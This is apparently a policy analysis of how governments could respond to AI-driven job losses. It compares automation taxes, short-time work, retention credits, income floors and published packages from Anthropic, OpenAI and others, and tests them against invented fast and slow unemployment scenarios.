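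Paying the same 10 million people an income floor of $15,000 each would cost a third as much as employing them. The extra $300 billion pays for care and repairs that somebody values, and for the routine that many people want from a job. Whether that is worth the money depends on how useful the work is, so the quality of the projects matters more than the number of jobs.

It would be sensible to fund training and wages for care jobs that are vacant today, and to keep a list of further projects with job descriptions, training plans and supervisors. Filling the vacancies is useful however fast AI progresses. The list costs little and would help public hiring start sooner if jobs became scarce. Casar would rather build capacity for a crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one that does. That is a good argument for the list, but a weaker one for hiring millions of people immediately.

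### Computing power and open models for poorer countries

Many poorer countries have no large AI company to tax and too little money for a public jobs programme. At the July workshop, participants who discussed countries outside the United States favoured wider access to open models trained on local data and in local languages. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, so a clinic or a small firm could use AI without paying a foreign provider for every answer, and more of the gains would stay in the country.

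Governments can own or rent computers on which universities, public bodies and local firms run AI models. This public computing capacity can share gains that would otherwise go only to those who can afford to buy access, but it is expensive, and participants were especially wary of loans for countries that already have heavy debts. A government that borrowed $500 million at 8 percent to build a data centre and repaid the loan over five years would owe about $125 million a year, usually in dollars. If its currency lost a fifth of its value, each payment would cost 25 percent more in local money. The chips may also be several generations old by the time the loan is repaid.

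Local data are a much better investment than hardware, because their value depends less on how fast AI improves. Recordings, translations and records in a country's own languages can train each new generation of models, and they would still be useful if progress stalled. Governments would need people's consent to collect them and would have to protect private information. Renting computing power, or sharing a centre that donors fund with grants, avoids most of the risk of buying hardware but leaves the country dependent on whoever owns the machines.

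Open models can also put people out of work. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, cheap downloadable models are one reason why AI with modest capabilities displaces many workers. A country that encourages the use of open models therefore needs a way to support people who lose their jobs, but half of the world's population has no social protection. A government with little money may do better to invest in a system for paying people before it invests in a data centre.

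## Slowing the loss of jobs

The measures discussed so far help people after AI has reduced the demand for their work. A government could also try to spread the job losses over more years. In the invented occupation of a million people, where 4 percent leave on their own each year, a 15 percent fall in demand causes 110,000 layoffs if it happens within one year and none if it is spread evenly over four.

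Slowing automation also delays its benefits, so a government needs a reason to slow it rather than just compensate the people it harms. The main reason economists give is that firms may automate faster than is best for society.

### Why firms may automate too fast

When firms automate an occupation, its workers usually need years to move to another one. Their income falls and later partly recovers. Many would like to borrow in the meantime, but few lenders will accept future wages as security. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi 2024) shows that slow moves between occupations and limited borrowing together make automation too fast.

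Suppose a firm can replace a bookkeeper now or in a year. Waiting would cost the firm $10,000 in profit and leave the bookkeeper $9,000 better off that year. Counting only that year, replacing the bookkeeper now is efficient, because the firm gains $1,000 more than the bookkeeper loses. But the bookkeeper can't borrow, and would give up $12,000 in three years to have the $9,000 now. At 5 percent interest, that payment is worth about $10,400 today, more than the delay costs the firm. Both would gain if the firm waited in exchange for the payment, but the firm has no way to make the bookkeeper pay in three years, so it automates now.

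The argument therefore does not depend on caring more about bookkeepers than about shareholders. But lending or giving the bookkeeper money would solve the problem more directly. Beraja and Zorzi treat a tax on automation as the second-best choice, for governments that can't get enough money to displaced workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, similarly find that guiding innovation towards technology that increases demand for labour does more good where safety nets work badly.

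Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, argue from fairness instead. In their model, each kind of job is an island. A new technology reaches some islands and gets cheaper every year, and workers there can earn no more than the technology costs. Each year, a fixed share of them moves to islands that the technology has not reached, where wages are rising. Everybody gains in the long run, but the people who move late lose a lot first. From American data on routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers move each year, so about three-quarters would still be in those jobs after ten years.

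In this model, a temporary tax helps much more than slower invention does. Suppose a machine costs $40,000 a year and the government taxes it at 10 percent. The worker who competes with it can now earn $44,000, and most of the extra $4,000 is a transfer from customers. The economy loses only when the tax stops a firm from automating, and then it loses less than $4,000, because a firm that could save more would still buy the machine. If slower invention instead kept the machine's actual cost at $44,000, the economy would lose $4,000 on every machine used. Lehr and Restrepo estimate no gain from slower technical progress, even without a tax. Their argument supports slowing the use of AI to replace people, but not slowing the improvement of AI.

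A third argument is that dismissed workers spend less, and most of that loss falls on other firms. If a dismissal reduces spending in a market of ten equal firms by $20,000, the firm that dismissed the worker loses $2,000 in sales and its rivals lose $18,000. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the best tax charges the firm for the $18,000. The problem shrinks if shareholders spend their gains or the government replaces the lost wages.

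### What the models recommend

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automation technology would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. The income of workers in routine jobs fell 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. Over their lifetimes, these workers were 1 to 3 percent worse off, and the tax would have turned that loss into a gain of up to 1 percent.

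Beraja and Zorzi recommend a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and disappears by year 25. Half of the automation would then take 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent. The overall gain would be 0.2 percent. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 each, and the total would far exceed the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

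These gains are small, and they come from decades of fairly slow change. If AI advances faster but workers change occupations no faster than before, the case for slowing it gets stronger. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years from 1990. That speed would have been right only if 20 percent of the affected workers could change jobs each year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3 percent could. A tax that slows gradual automation may still do little against a sudden fall in the price of AI.

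### Short-time work

Short-time work lets an employer cut hours instead of jobs. The employer applies with evidence that its business has shrunk, and the government pays workers part of the wages they lose. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, paid up to 67 percent of lost net pay. According to VoxEU, 1.5 million workers, about 3.5 percent of the labour force, were on the scheme at its peak in the 2009 recession.

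The IMF's *Kurzarbeit* (2020) notes that Germany was the only G7 country where employment did not fall that year, even though its GDP fell by almost 6 percent. Short-time work explains about a third of the reduction in hours per worker, and most of the rest came from workers using up overtime credits and saved leave. The World Economic Forum's *Can reducing working hours save jobs?* (2013) cites an estimate that the scheme's permanent rules saved 466,000 jobs, about 1 percent of the labour force. Cooper, Meyer and Schott estimate, using a model described on VoxEU, that unemployment would have risen by about 4 percentage points without short-time work, instead of less than 1. The estimates differ partly because the lower one leaves out the extra help Germany added during the crisis.

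Results from Italy are less encouraging. *Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2019) found that firms on the Italian scheme cut hours per worker by 40 percent and kept 40 percent more employees than similar firms without it. But the subsidy lasted at most a year, and the jobs disappeared soon after it ended. Two years later, workers who had been on the scheme were no more likely to have a job than similar workers whose firms had laid them off.

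The main difference between Germany and Italy was how long the slump lasted. German workers had recovered their earnings after three years, while Italian workers still earned 30 percent less than before. Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre (2022) conclude in *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?* that short-time work is effective against large temporary shocks but less effective against lasting ones.

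Job losses from AI would often be lasting. Suppose an occupation of a million people used short-time work to avoid all layoffs while demand fell by 15 percent a year. In the first year, everyone who stayed would work 11 percent fewer hours. After five years, 815,000 people would share enough work for 444,000, and the government would be subsidising almost half of every working week with no end in sight. A firm that automates while its sales are growing would not qualify for the subsidy, because it could not show that its business had shrunk.

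If change is slow, the scheme costs little because firms can use it only in a downturn. It would help most in a recession, when many firms might otherwise make postponed job cuts at once. About half of American states already have a version, so it needs few new institutions, but few firms use it. It does nothing for graduates looking for a first job. In Germany during the pandemic, it mostly protected people with higher incomes, while unemployment insurance protected younger and less educated workers, according to Giupponi and colleagues.

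Critics also say that short-time work props up weak firms. In Italy, the least productive firms were three times as likely to use it as more productive ones, and it slowed hiring at healthier firms nearby. However, VoxEU's *When short-time work works* reports that the French scheme mainly helped firms with heavy debts, which then recovered quickly, and that each saved job cost only 7 percent of average labour costs. As a remedy, Giupponi and Landais propose making firms pay part of the subsidy, according to Bocconi University, so that firms apply only if they expect to need their workers again.

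### Tax credits for keeping staff

Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Unlike short-time work, these credits could help at a firm whose sales are growing.

If change is slow, a credit for keeping workers mostly pays for jobs that firms would have kept anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 bookkeepers gets $10,000 a year for each one it keeps. If it would have kept 95 without the credit, the government pays $1 million a year to save five jobs, or $200,000 for each. If change is fast and the firm would have kept only 40, the same $1 million saves 60 jobs, at about $17,000 each.

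But the credit is least likely to work when it would be the best value. If a bookkeeper costs $90,000 a year and can bring in $85,000 in a new role, a $10,000 credit is enough for the firm to keep them. If AI can also do most of the new role and the bookkeeper brings in only $50,000, the firm will turn down the credit.

Anthropic acknowledges the risks of fraud and of propping up unproductive firms, and cites research on a pandemic relief programme that attracted widespread fraud. A firm could claim the credit by changing a bookkeeper's job title. The government could reduce the risk by paying only after two years, and only if wage records show that the same people are still employed. This would catch firms that invent employees, but not those that invent new roles for existing staff. A small trial in one industry would show how much of the money changes firms' behaviour.

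### Taxes on automation and tokens

Some governments already tax automation or have considered it. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada taxes self-driving vehicles, and the parliament of the Swiss canton of Geneva proposed a tax on automated checkouts. In New York, legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from those companies, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026).

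Taxes of the size recommended based on the models change a firm's decision only when a machine costs nearly as much as a worker. The table compares a bookkeeper who costs $90,000 a year with AI systems that do the same work at different prices.

| Yearly cost of the AI system | Cost with a 10% tax | Tax needed to make it cost as much as the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| $85,000 | $93,500 | 6% |
| $60,000 | $66,000 | 50% |
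| $3,000 | $3,300 | 2,900% |

A modest tax is therefore effective at delaying automation if AI becomes cheaper gradually, since at any time many firms are close to the point where replacing a worker saves money. It does very little if the price of AI collapses. A tax of 2,900 percent would also stop firms from using AI for work that nobody used to do and give them a strong reason to buy AI abroad.

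Another weakness of using a token tax to slow job losses is that a hospital using AI to help nurses pays the same rate as an insurer using it to replace clerks. The tax therefore discourages improvements to existing tools, which Sytsma found worth encouraging, as well as the automation that displaces people.

A better starting point may be to stop rewarding automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes favour capital over labour, which leads firms to automate too much. They estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the optimal one would raise employment by about 4 percent. That would be useful even if AI changed little, although another tax would have to replace the revenue lost by lowering taxes on wages.

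### Staffing rules and bargaining

A rule that a person must do a job remains effective however cheap AI becomes. Illinois passed laws in 2025 that forbid using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and California law requires community college faculty to be human. Bills in several states would protect other workers, including truck drivers and teachers.

Rules that bar AI from certain jobs do more harm as AI improves. If an AI system became as good as a therapist at treating mild anxiety, a ban would leave some patients waiting months for care they could have had at once. If AI improves slowly, the harm is small at first, but lawmakers may find it hard to repeal a rule that protects a profession's jobs. A rule with an end date, or one that expires when AI meets a published safety standard, would limit the harm.

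"Human in the loop" laws are more common. They require human judgement when software helps make sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. They may protect patients well, but they save few jobs. Suppose 100 clerks each decide 20 claims a day. If AI drafts the decisions and a clerk can approve 200 a day, ten clerks can do all the work and the firm still complies.

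Workers can also negotiate their own limits on AI. Hollywood screenwriters won protections against AI in 2023 after a long strike. Because the two sides know the work and can revise their agreement, bargaining does little harm if AI turns out to matter less than workers feared. But fewer than 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings reports that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. Expanding bargaining rights would take years. If AI advances quickly, a strike also loses much of its force once an employer can operate without the strikers.

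### Competitors that do not slow down

A firm that automates slowly while its rivals cut costs will lose customers and may eventually have to dismiss everyone. Voluntary promises to automate slowly are therefore weak. For the same reason, Anthropic wants any rules on the pace of displacement to cover all firms equally, though it would support such rules only at recession-level unemployment. If every insurer pays the same tax on replacing clerks, none gains an advantage over the others by moving first.

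Rules that apply equally to all firms in a country do not bind firms abroad, so a foreign accounting service that uses AI could undercut a domestic one that has to keep its bookkeepers. The problem is small for hospitals, schools and restaurants, whose customers are nearby, and large for software, accounting and customer support, where AI is strongest. Lehr and Restrepo's reasoning would also justify a temporary tax on imports that displace workers, and they calculate a tax of 5 to 10 percent for Chinese goods in the 1990s. Taxing services sold online would be harder, and other countries might retaliate.

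Lost growth is a stronger objection if other countries keep automating. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, other workers lose little, but the model does not include a rival country that gains a lead. A government can limit the lost growth by restricting only the replacement of workers, and not AI research or new uses of AI. Brookings likewise describes such measures as "brakes" on labour automation, not on AI adoption in general.

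### Using the time

Slowing automation helps only if workers or governments use the extra years. If 2.7 percent of workers leave an automated occupation each year, as Lehr and Restrepo estimate, about 35 percent have left after 16 years and about 45 percent after 22. A six-year delay therefore gives only another tenth of them time to leave. If better training and job search raised the yearly rate to 5 percent, about 55 percent would leave within 16 years without any delay, and about two-thirds within 22.

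Bayraktar finds a similarly large effect from skills. In the model, when automation makes it easier for low-skilled workers to move up instead of harder, consumption and output rise substantially even though the amount of automation stays the same. Revenue from an automation tax could help pay for this. *The AI Layoff Trap* favours spending it on displaced workers, with cash at first and retraining for the longer term, because returning the money to firms would give those workers nothing.

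Governments could also use the extra time to prepare for layoffs. Replacing a state's unemployment claims system can take six years, about as long as the delay in Beraja and Zorzi's model. A government that taxed automation for six years without repairing its claims system would still be unprepared for the layoffs it had postponed.

Timing also matters for policies that slow job loss. In the model in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms ignore the spending that their payrolls support, and dismissed teams are expensive to rebuild. If enough firms still have their teams, it is best to rebuild the lost ones. If fewer do, it is best to keep the remaining teams, and if very few do, to let automation continue.

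Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering technology to favour workers becomes more useful up to a critical threshold. Past that threshold, steering becomes less useful, and the government should do more to redistribute income instead. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for AI, but a country well past it would be paying firms to keep people in work that machines do better.

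Short-time work, retention credits and staffing rules all deliver income through a job. If jobs stayed scarce, these measures would protect people who already had work and leave out everyone else, and the protected workers would have good reason to oppose moving the money elsewhere. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures for this reason. A government could write the phase-out into the original law. For example, a retention credit could shrink by a quarter each year, with the savings going to an income floor for people without work. For short-time work, the phase-out could depend on whether firms restore their workers' hours, as German firms did in 2010. If most firms in an industry had not done so after a year, the government could stop subsidising the jobs and support the workers directly.

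## Published packages tested against fast and slow change

Since late 2025, AI companies, economists and think tanks have published packages that combine many of the measures governments could use. Most packages scale help to the size of the disruption. That works only if help can start before anyone knows which kind of disruption has begun, and if a package's measures do not undermine each other.

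### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its framework for the United States in June 2026. It recommends three measures whatever happens: better statistics, a government unit that tracks AI's effects, and repairs to the benefit system. Its other recommendations depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with more people having to change jobs | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, better job matching |
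| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, extra help in the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people with no other support, rules and incentives that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Unemployment insurance that lengthens automatically, larger wage insurance, wider monthly payments, a common floor for benefits, new taxes, more paid care work, possibly a basic income or public wealth fund |

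The accounts would build on those the federal government has started to open for newborns. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults starting work and people in exposed occupations, and would let owners withdraw money to retrain or move. The federal accounts can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company wants them to hold shares in AI companies too. It acknowledges that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, but puts them in Tier 1 because money invested early has longer to grow.

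The monthly payments in Tier 2, which Anthropic calls basic needs relief, would go to displaced workers who have run out of unemployment benefits and to new entrants to the workforce who have searched for some time without finding a job. Most other measures miss these groups. People who took jobs in fields with staff shortages, such as child care, would get larger payments.

Tier 3 is unfinished. Anthropic names possible taxes and payments but says it is not ready to advocate specific ones. It also expects to phase out some lower-tier measures that tie income to a job, most plausibly wage insurance and retention credits, yet Tier 3 includes larger and longer-lasting wage insurance. If wage insurance covered half the loss, someone whose pay fell from $130,000 to $70,000 would get $30,000 a year, while someone with no job might get an income floor of $15,000. That gap would be hard to defend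 if most people without jobs had no chance of finding one.

Anthropic based its recommendations on AI that exists today or will arrive within about a year. It admits that AI progress may make some of them inadequate before anyone can implement them.

The company also sells the technology that the framework responds to, so it has reasons to prefer some measures over others. Taxpayers would fund nearly everything in Tier 1, and the retention credits would go to firms that adopt AI. Letting the accounts hold AI shares would give companies like Anthropic new buyers for their stock. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a list of ideas mostly from outside economists, included taxes on tokens or computing power among the responses to moderate disruption. Eight months later, the framework mentioned levies on AI use only as candidates for Tier 3.

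Other evidence suggests the company has motives beyond protecting its sales. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. It would support rules on the pace of displacement at Tier 2, and it has committed $200 million to research and trials of economic policies.

### Marinescu's two-part design

Marinescu starts from the same uncertainty but proposes different support for different kinds of joblessness. AI Adjustment Insurance would give longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to people who lose their jobs because of AI. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount, which the government could raise if jobs became scarce across the economy.

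In *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, the economist explains how the dividend would work. A sales tax on all digital companies, almost zero at first, would go into a fund that pays its returns to people. If jobs disappeared for good, the government would raise the tax and extend it to the whole economy.

The fund would be too small to help much if change were fast. If digital companies sold $2 trillion a year in the United States, a 1 percent tax would raise $20 billion a year. After three years, with 7 percent returns, the fund would hold about $64 billion. Paying out 4 percent a year would give each of 340 million Americans less than $8 a year. Spending the whole fund on people without work would give about 4.3 million of them $15,000 each, but only for one year. A large dividend would therefore require large new taxes.

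Andrey Fradkin, one of the interviewers, raises the related objection that AI might put many people out of work within five years, well before it makes the economy rich enough to support them. Marinescu answers that this is why governments should set money aside early. She thinks a massive net loss of jobs is possible but not the most likely outcome, and expects people to move to new jobs in several rounds.

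Officials running the insurance would have to identify who lost a job because of AI. Marinescu suggests checking whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the firm recently bought AI software. She accepts that this test would wrongly include some people and wrongly exclude others. It is simpler than proving what caused each layoff, but it would miss a bookkeeper whose small employer closed because larger rivals used AI.

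### OpenAI, Carnegie and the July workshop

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, higher taxes on capital and possibly on automated labour, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. The paper also urges employers to turn savings from AI into better benefits or trials of a four-day week. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once* reports that safety nets would also expand automatically when disruption crossed set thresholds.

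OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* leaves the difficult choices open. Progress.org's summary points out that it gives no tax rate, fund size, source of funding or timetable. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics consider the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* is more sympathetic, though it notes that OpenAI has a large financial interest in the spread of AI. The institute's main worry is that OpenAI would tie some temporary help to job losses in particular industries, which could exclude as many people as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

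Tawil's paper for Carnegie recommends less than the others. He looks for steps that the alarmed, the patient and the excited could all accept, and finds two. Governments, companies and researchers should collect better data on how reliable AI is, how intensively firms use it, and whether it helps workers or replaces them. Researchers should also design and pilot wage insurance and short training courses for occupations that are likely to shrink. Many in even the patient camp expect some occupations, such as customer service, to shrink a lot within 15 years.

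The July workshop held by Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust produced a list of popular ideas rather than a worked-out package. Its 46 participants, about a third of them from industry, voted for the proposals they found most promising. In the American discussions, taxes on AI wealth, wider collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance, universal services and training through community colleges drew more support. In the global discussions, participants also favoured public purchasing rules that protect workers and a say for workers in how employers use AI. Some Americans opposed government stakes in AI companies, and the strongest objections in the global group were to pausing AI agents already in use. The organisers planned to publish a fuller report on the scenarios in autumn 2026 and tested recommendations by the end of the year.

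Agreement between these packages is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same companies had a part in them. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's economic advisory board. The steering committee for the workshop includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Partnership on AI. The newest package, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (December 2026), is the report of a task force that the think tank ran with the chip maker Nvidia. Such groups will probably agree more easily on public spending than on limits to the use of AI.

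### Four courses of events

To compare the packages, suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and follows one of four invented paths. Each percentage point is about 1.7 million Americans.

| Course | Unemployment | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | Stays between 4% and 5% for ten years | Firms hire fewer young people; hours and pay shrink |
| Shock that fades | Rises 0.6 points a month to 10% in month 10, then falls to 5% by the end of year three | Most people find new jobs |
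| Lasting scarcity | Rises 0.6 points a month to 16% in month 20 and stays there | Few vacancies in any occupation |
| False alarm | Rises 0.2 points a month to 4.8% in month 4, then falls back within a year | Firms announce AI layoffs; AI shares lose half their value |

The shock that fades and the lasting scarcity look identical for the first ten months. The next table shows what each package would do if Congress had already passed it and Anthropic's tiers started at the unemployment rates Anthropic names.

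| Course | Package | What starts, and when | Who is left out, or what goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | Anthropic | Tier 1 from the start, and nothing more | Graduates without a first job; people with too few hours |
| | Marinescu | Insurance after each AI layoff; a tiny dividend | The same people, apart from the dividend |
| | OpenAI | Wealth fund and portable benefits | Anyone whose losses do not show up in the chosen indicator |
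| Shock that fades | Anthropic | Tier 2 in month 10 | People whose benefits ran out earlier |
| | Marinescu | Insurance after each AI layoff | People laid off because customers spend less |
| | OpenAI | Extra benefits at an unstated threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Lasting scarcity | Anthropic | Tier 2 in month 10; Tier 3 in month 19 or never | People on short hours until Tier 3 |
| | Marinescu | Insurance; a larger dividend once the tax rises | People whose insurance ends before that |
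| | OpenAI | Temporary benefits; returns from the fund | People still jobless when the benefits end |
| False alarm | Anthropic | Tier 1 only | Retention credits go to jobs that were safe |
| | Marinescu | Insurance for a few people | Little is wasted |
| | OpenAI | Possibly extra benefits | The fund loses money on any AI shares |

Tawil's steps would be the same in every course. They would waste very little in a false alarm and help officials recognise the other three courses sooner. But only people in the pilots would receive help, so a second package needs to be ready to follow his. Tawil also warns that adoption might stay slow for years, as the patient camp expects, and then suddenly speed up, as the alarmed camp expects, once a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles.

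In the slow erosion scenario, which the evidence so far most resembles, none of the packages does much for young people looking for a first job. Anthropic's monthly payments would help them, but the payments belong to Tier 2, which the country never reaches. Anthropic also tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but it does not say how far any of these would have to move before help starts.

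Some likely outcomes also fall between the tiers. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, which is closest to what the median American adult expects, employment in cognitive jobs falls 4 percent by 2030. If cognitive workers make up 60 percent of the workforce and everyone who loses such a job stays unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise to about 6.4 percent, well short of Tier 2.

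Tier 3 may also start too late. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If cognitive workers again make up 60 percent of the labor force and unemployment among everybody else is 4 percent, the national rate is still below 14 percent. The actual rate was almost 15 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933. Tier 3 might therefore not start even if AI transformed the economy, unless the government also used another indicator, such as workers' share of income, which falls sharply in that scenario.

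In the shock that fades, Marinescu's insurance would start fastest, because each layoff triggers help for that worker. But laid-off people spend less, so restaurants and shops would then lay off staff too, and the insurance would not cover those workers because they could not show that AI was the cause. Anthropic's Tier 2 would cover both groups, but it could come late. Someone laid off in month 1 runs out of benefits after about three months in Florida and six in most states, but unemployment reaches 10 percent only in month 10. The existing Extended Benefits programme would fill part of the gap from month 6 in states that use its easier test.

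In the lasting scarcity scenario, unemployment insurance and monthly payments would have to provide most of the support, because nobody could set up a basic income or build a large fund in time. Returns from shares would help little. If the government owned 5 percent of the leading AI companies, a stake worth perhaps $700 billion, and paid out 4 percent of its value a year, the resulting $28 billion would provide $15,000 each to fewer than 2 million of the 27 million unemployed people. A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that such a stake is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage.

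The false alarm would do the most harm to packages that rely on AI shares. Futurism criticises OpenAI for tying the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

### How the measures affect each other

Some measures are more useful together. A national payment system speeds up any cash benefit, and payday wage records help with both wage insurance and benefits that shrink as earnings rise. Marinescu combines the parts of her insurance plan because they offset each other's drawbacks. Longer benefits may lead some people to look for work less, while wage insurance and training encourage them to move to a new job.

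Other measures compete for the same money. If firms claimed a $10,000 retention credit for each of 20 million employees, it would cost $200 billion a year, enough to pay a $15,000 income floor to 13 million people without work. If jobs stayed scarce, the government would need that money for the floor, but the 20 million workers and their employers would want to keep the credits.

Anthropic's accounts could similarly make its own later tiers harder to pass. Suppose 100 million people each held $2,000 of AI shares in their accounts, and a rule that slowed displacement cut the value of those shares by a fifth. Each would lose $400, and Congress would be considering the rule just as unemployment approached 10 percent and many families were short of money. If the accounts held only funds that track the whole stock market, the loss and the opposition would both be much smaller.

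Measures can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. Five of the six main measures in Anthropic's first tier (wage insurance, training, job matching, licensing reform and retention credits) work only if employers want workers. If firms had no use for more staff, only the sixth, the accounts, would still work. A package therefore needs at least one measure that helps people when nobody is hiring.

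Benefits funded by a tax on wages fail for a related reason. Suppose every unemployed person receives half of the average wage. At 4 percent unemployment, a tax of about 2.1 percent on workers' wages covers the cost. At 16 percent, the tax has to be about 9.5 percent, because four times as many people claim benefits and fewer pay the tax. If employers pay it, as they do for American unemployment insurance, workers become more expensive just when firms are deciding whether to replace them. A government can borrow to cover the cost for a year or two, but if jobs stay scarce, it needs money from other sources.

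The measures also share offices and data. State unemployment agencies would probably handle both longer benefits and monthly payments, and the claims systems that failed in 2020 could delay both. All of Anthropic's tiers depend mainly on the unemployment rate, so if that rate doesn't reflect the damage, help will be late at every tier. Tying different measures to different indicators would be safer.

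### A combination that does not depend on one forecast

The fading shock and the lasting scarcity look the same at first, so a package should not require anyone to tell them apart. It could instead let each person's time without work decide what they receive. Unemployment insurance would come first and would last longer in a downturn. An income floor, similar to Anthropic's monthly payments, would take over when a person's benefits ran out. It would be open at any level of unemployment and would also cover people who had finished their education and searched for six months without finding a job.

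The cost of the floor would then adjust to the kind of shock automatically, rising when jobs are scarce, without officials having to predict how long the scarcity will last. Suppose 10 million people lose their jobs and can receive unemployment benefits for a year. If their chance of finding work is 25 percent a month, about 3 percent of them are still jobless when the benefits end, and a $15,000 floor for them costs about $5 billion a year. If the chance is 5 percent a month, 54 percent are still jobless and the floor costs $81 billion a year.

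The main danger is that people who never intended to work would register as jobseekers. About a fifth of Americans aged 25 to 54 have no job even in good years. If 5 million more people than expected joined, the floor would cost an extra $75 billion a year. The government could require claimants to have worked or studied in the previous two years and to show that they are looking for work. It could then drop the search requirement when vacancies became rare.

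The table adds the other measures that hold up best, with rough costs based on past programmes.

| Timing | Measure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | Repair claims systems and test them every year | $2 billion a year for five years |
| | Statistics on AI and jobs from an independent agency | Under $100 million a year |
| | Income floor after benefits end | $15 billion a year per million people |
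| | Wage insurance for 500,000 workers a year | $1.6 billion a year before savings |
| | 100,000 training places with funding for five years | $2.1 billion a year |
| | Small, regular purchases of shares across the whole economy | Depends on the return and the interest on any debt |
| Prepare | List of people and accounts for national payments | Several billion dollars if it includes a test payment |
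| | Draft laws for higher taxes on consumption and capital | Very little |
| | Plans, supervisors and training for public care jobs | Little until hiring starts |
| Leave to triggers | Longer unemployment benefits | Rises with unemployment |
| | Wider income floor and public hiring | Large, so two indicators should agree |
| | Temporary tax on replacing workers | Raises money, but delays some gains from AI |

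If a million people received the floor, the measures that start now would cost about $21 billion a year, excluding the share purchases. Paying every American $50 a month would cost almost ten times as much. Retention credits are not on the list because they mostly go to jobs that are safe anyway or that a modest credit cannot save.

In the slow erosion scenario, the income floor would reach graduates who could not find a first job, and wage insurance would help people who moved to worse-paid work, but people whose hours shrank would get little. A floor that topped up low earnings would cover them, but it would cost far more because many people with steady jobs would also qualify.

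In the shock that fades, a rule triggered by a rise in unemployment would extend benefits based on the month 2 figures, eight months before Anthropic's Tier 2, and few people would need the floor. The false alarm would also trigger the rule, in month 4, but this would cost little because only people who have used up their ordinary benefits receive the extension.

The lasting scarcity is the hardest test. If half of the 27 million unemployed had run out of benefits, the floor would cost about $200 billion a year, more than any of the early measures could fund. The government would have to borrow first and then raise taxes on consumption and capital, which it could do sooner if the laws were already written. If AI greatly increased output, the government would have enough income to tax. If AI displaced people without those gains, the government would have to choose between a lower floor and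 higher taxes on a poorer economy.

### Whether the combination could pass and last

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that current ideas for AI and jobs are not politically workable. Jacobs and Imas assess the feasibility of each of their eleven policies separately from its durability across scenarios, because a policy can work well in every future and still have no chance of passing.

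The combination above is open to Leicht's criticism. It asks Congress to spend money before most voters have lost anything, and the people it would help most would be poor and out of work, so they would have little influence. The United States has also recently moved in the opposite direction by taking back money for claims systems and letting Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse.

There are some reasons to expect support. Searchlight's polling found that losing jobs is Americans' greatest worry about AI. Its paper with the Niskanen Center, another think tank, argues that Congress should expand programmes for all unemployed workers, not only those who can prove that AI took their jobs. This broadens the coalition because people who fear a recession, an import shock or a factory closure also gain. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from Equitable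 Growth, similarly argues for acting now, because uncertainty about the pace of change is no reason to withhold help that workers could use today.

Federal money can also change what states are willing to do, as it did when the federal government temporarily paid the full cost of extended unemployment benefits. Minimum standards for unemployment insurance would probably need the same arrangement, because states that raise benefits on their own must raise taxes on their employers. Participants at the July workshop discussed why needed reforms to unemployment insurance have not yet happened, and the question of who pays is likely a large part of the reason.

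Marinescu offers another reason to act early. While people do not know whether they will win or lose from AI, they may agree to protect whoever loses, but once they know, the winners have less reason to share. This argument is stronger for ordinary workers, who cannot tell which they will be, than for owners of AI companies, who already have a good idea. In the RAND policy games that Sytsma reports on, players had to prepare for a period when social legitimacy might collapse along with economic stability. Such a collapse would make it extremely difficult to pass a new tax system.

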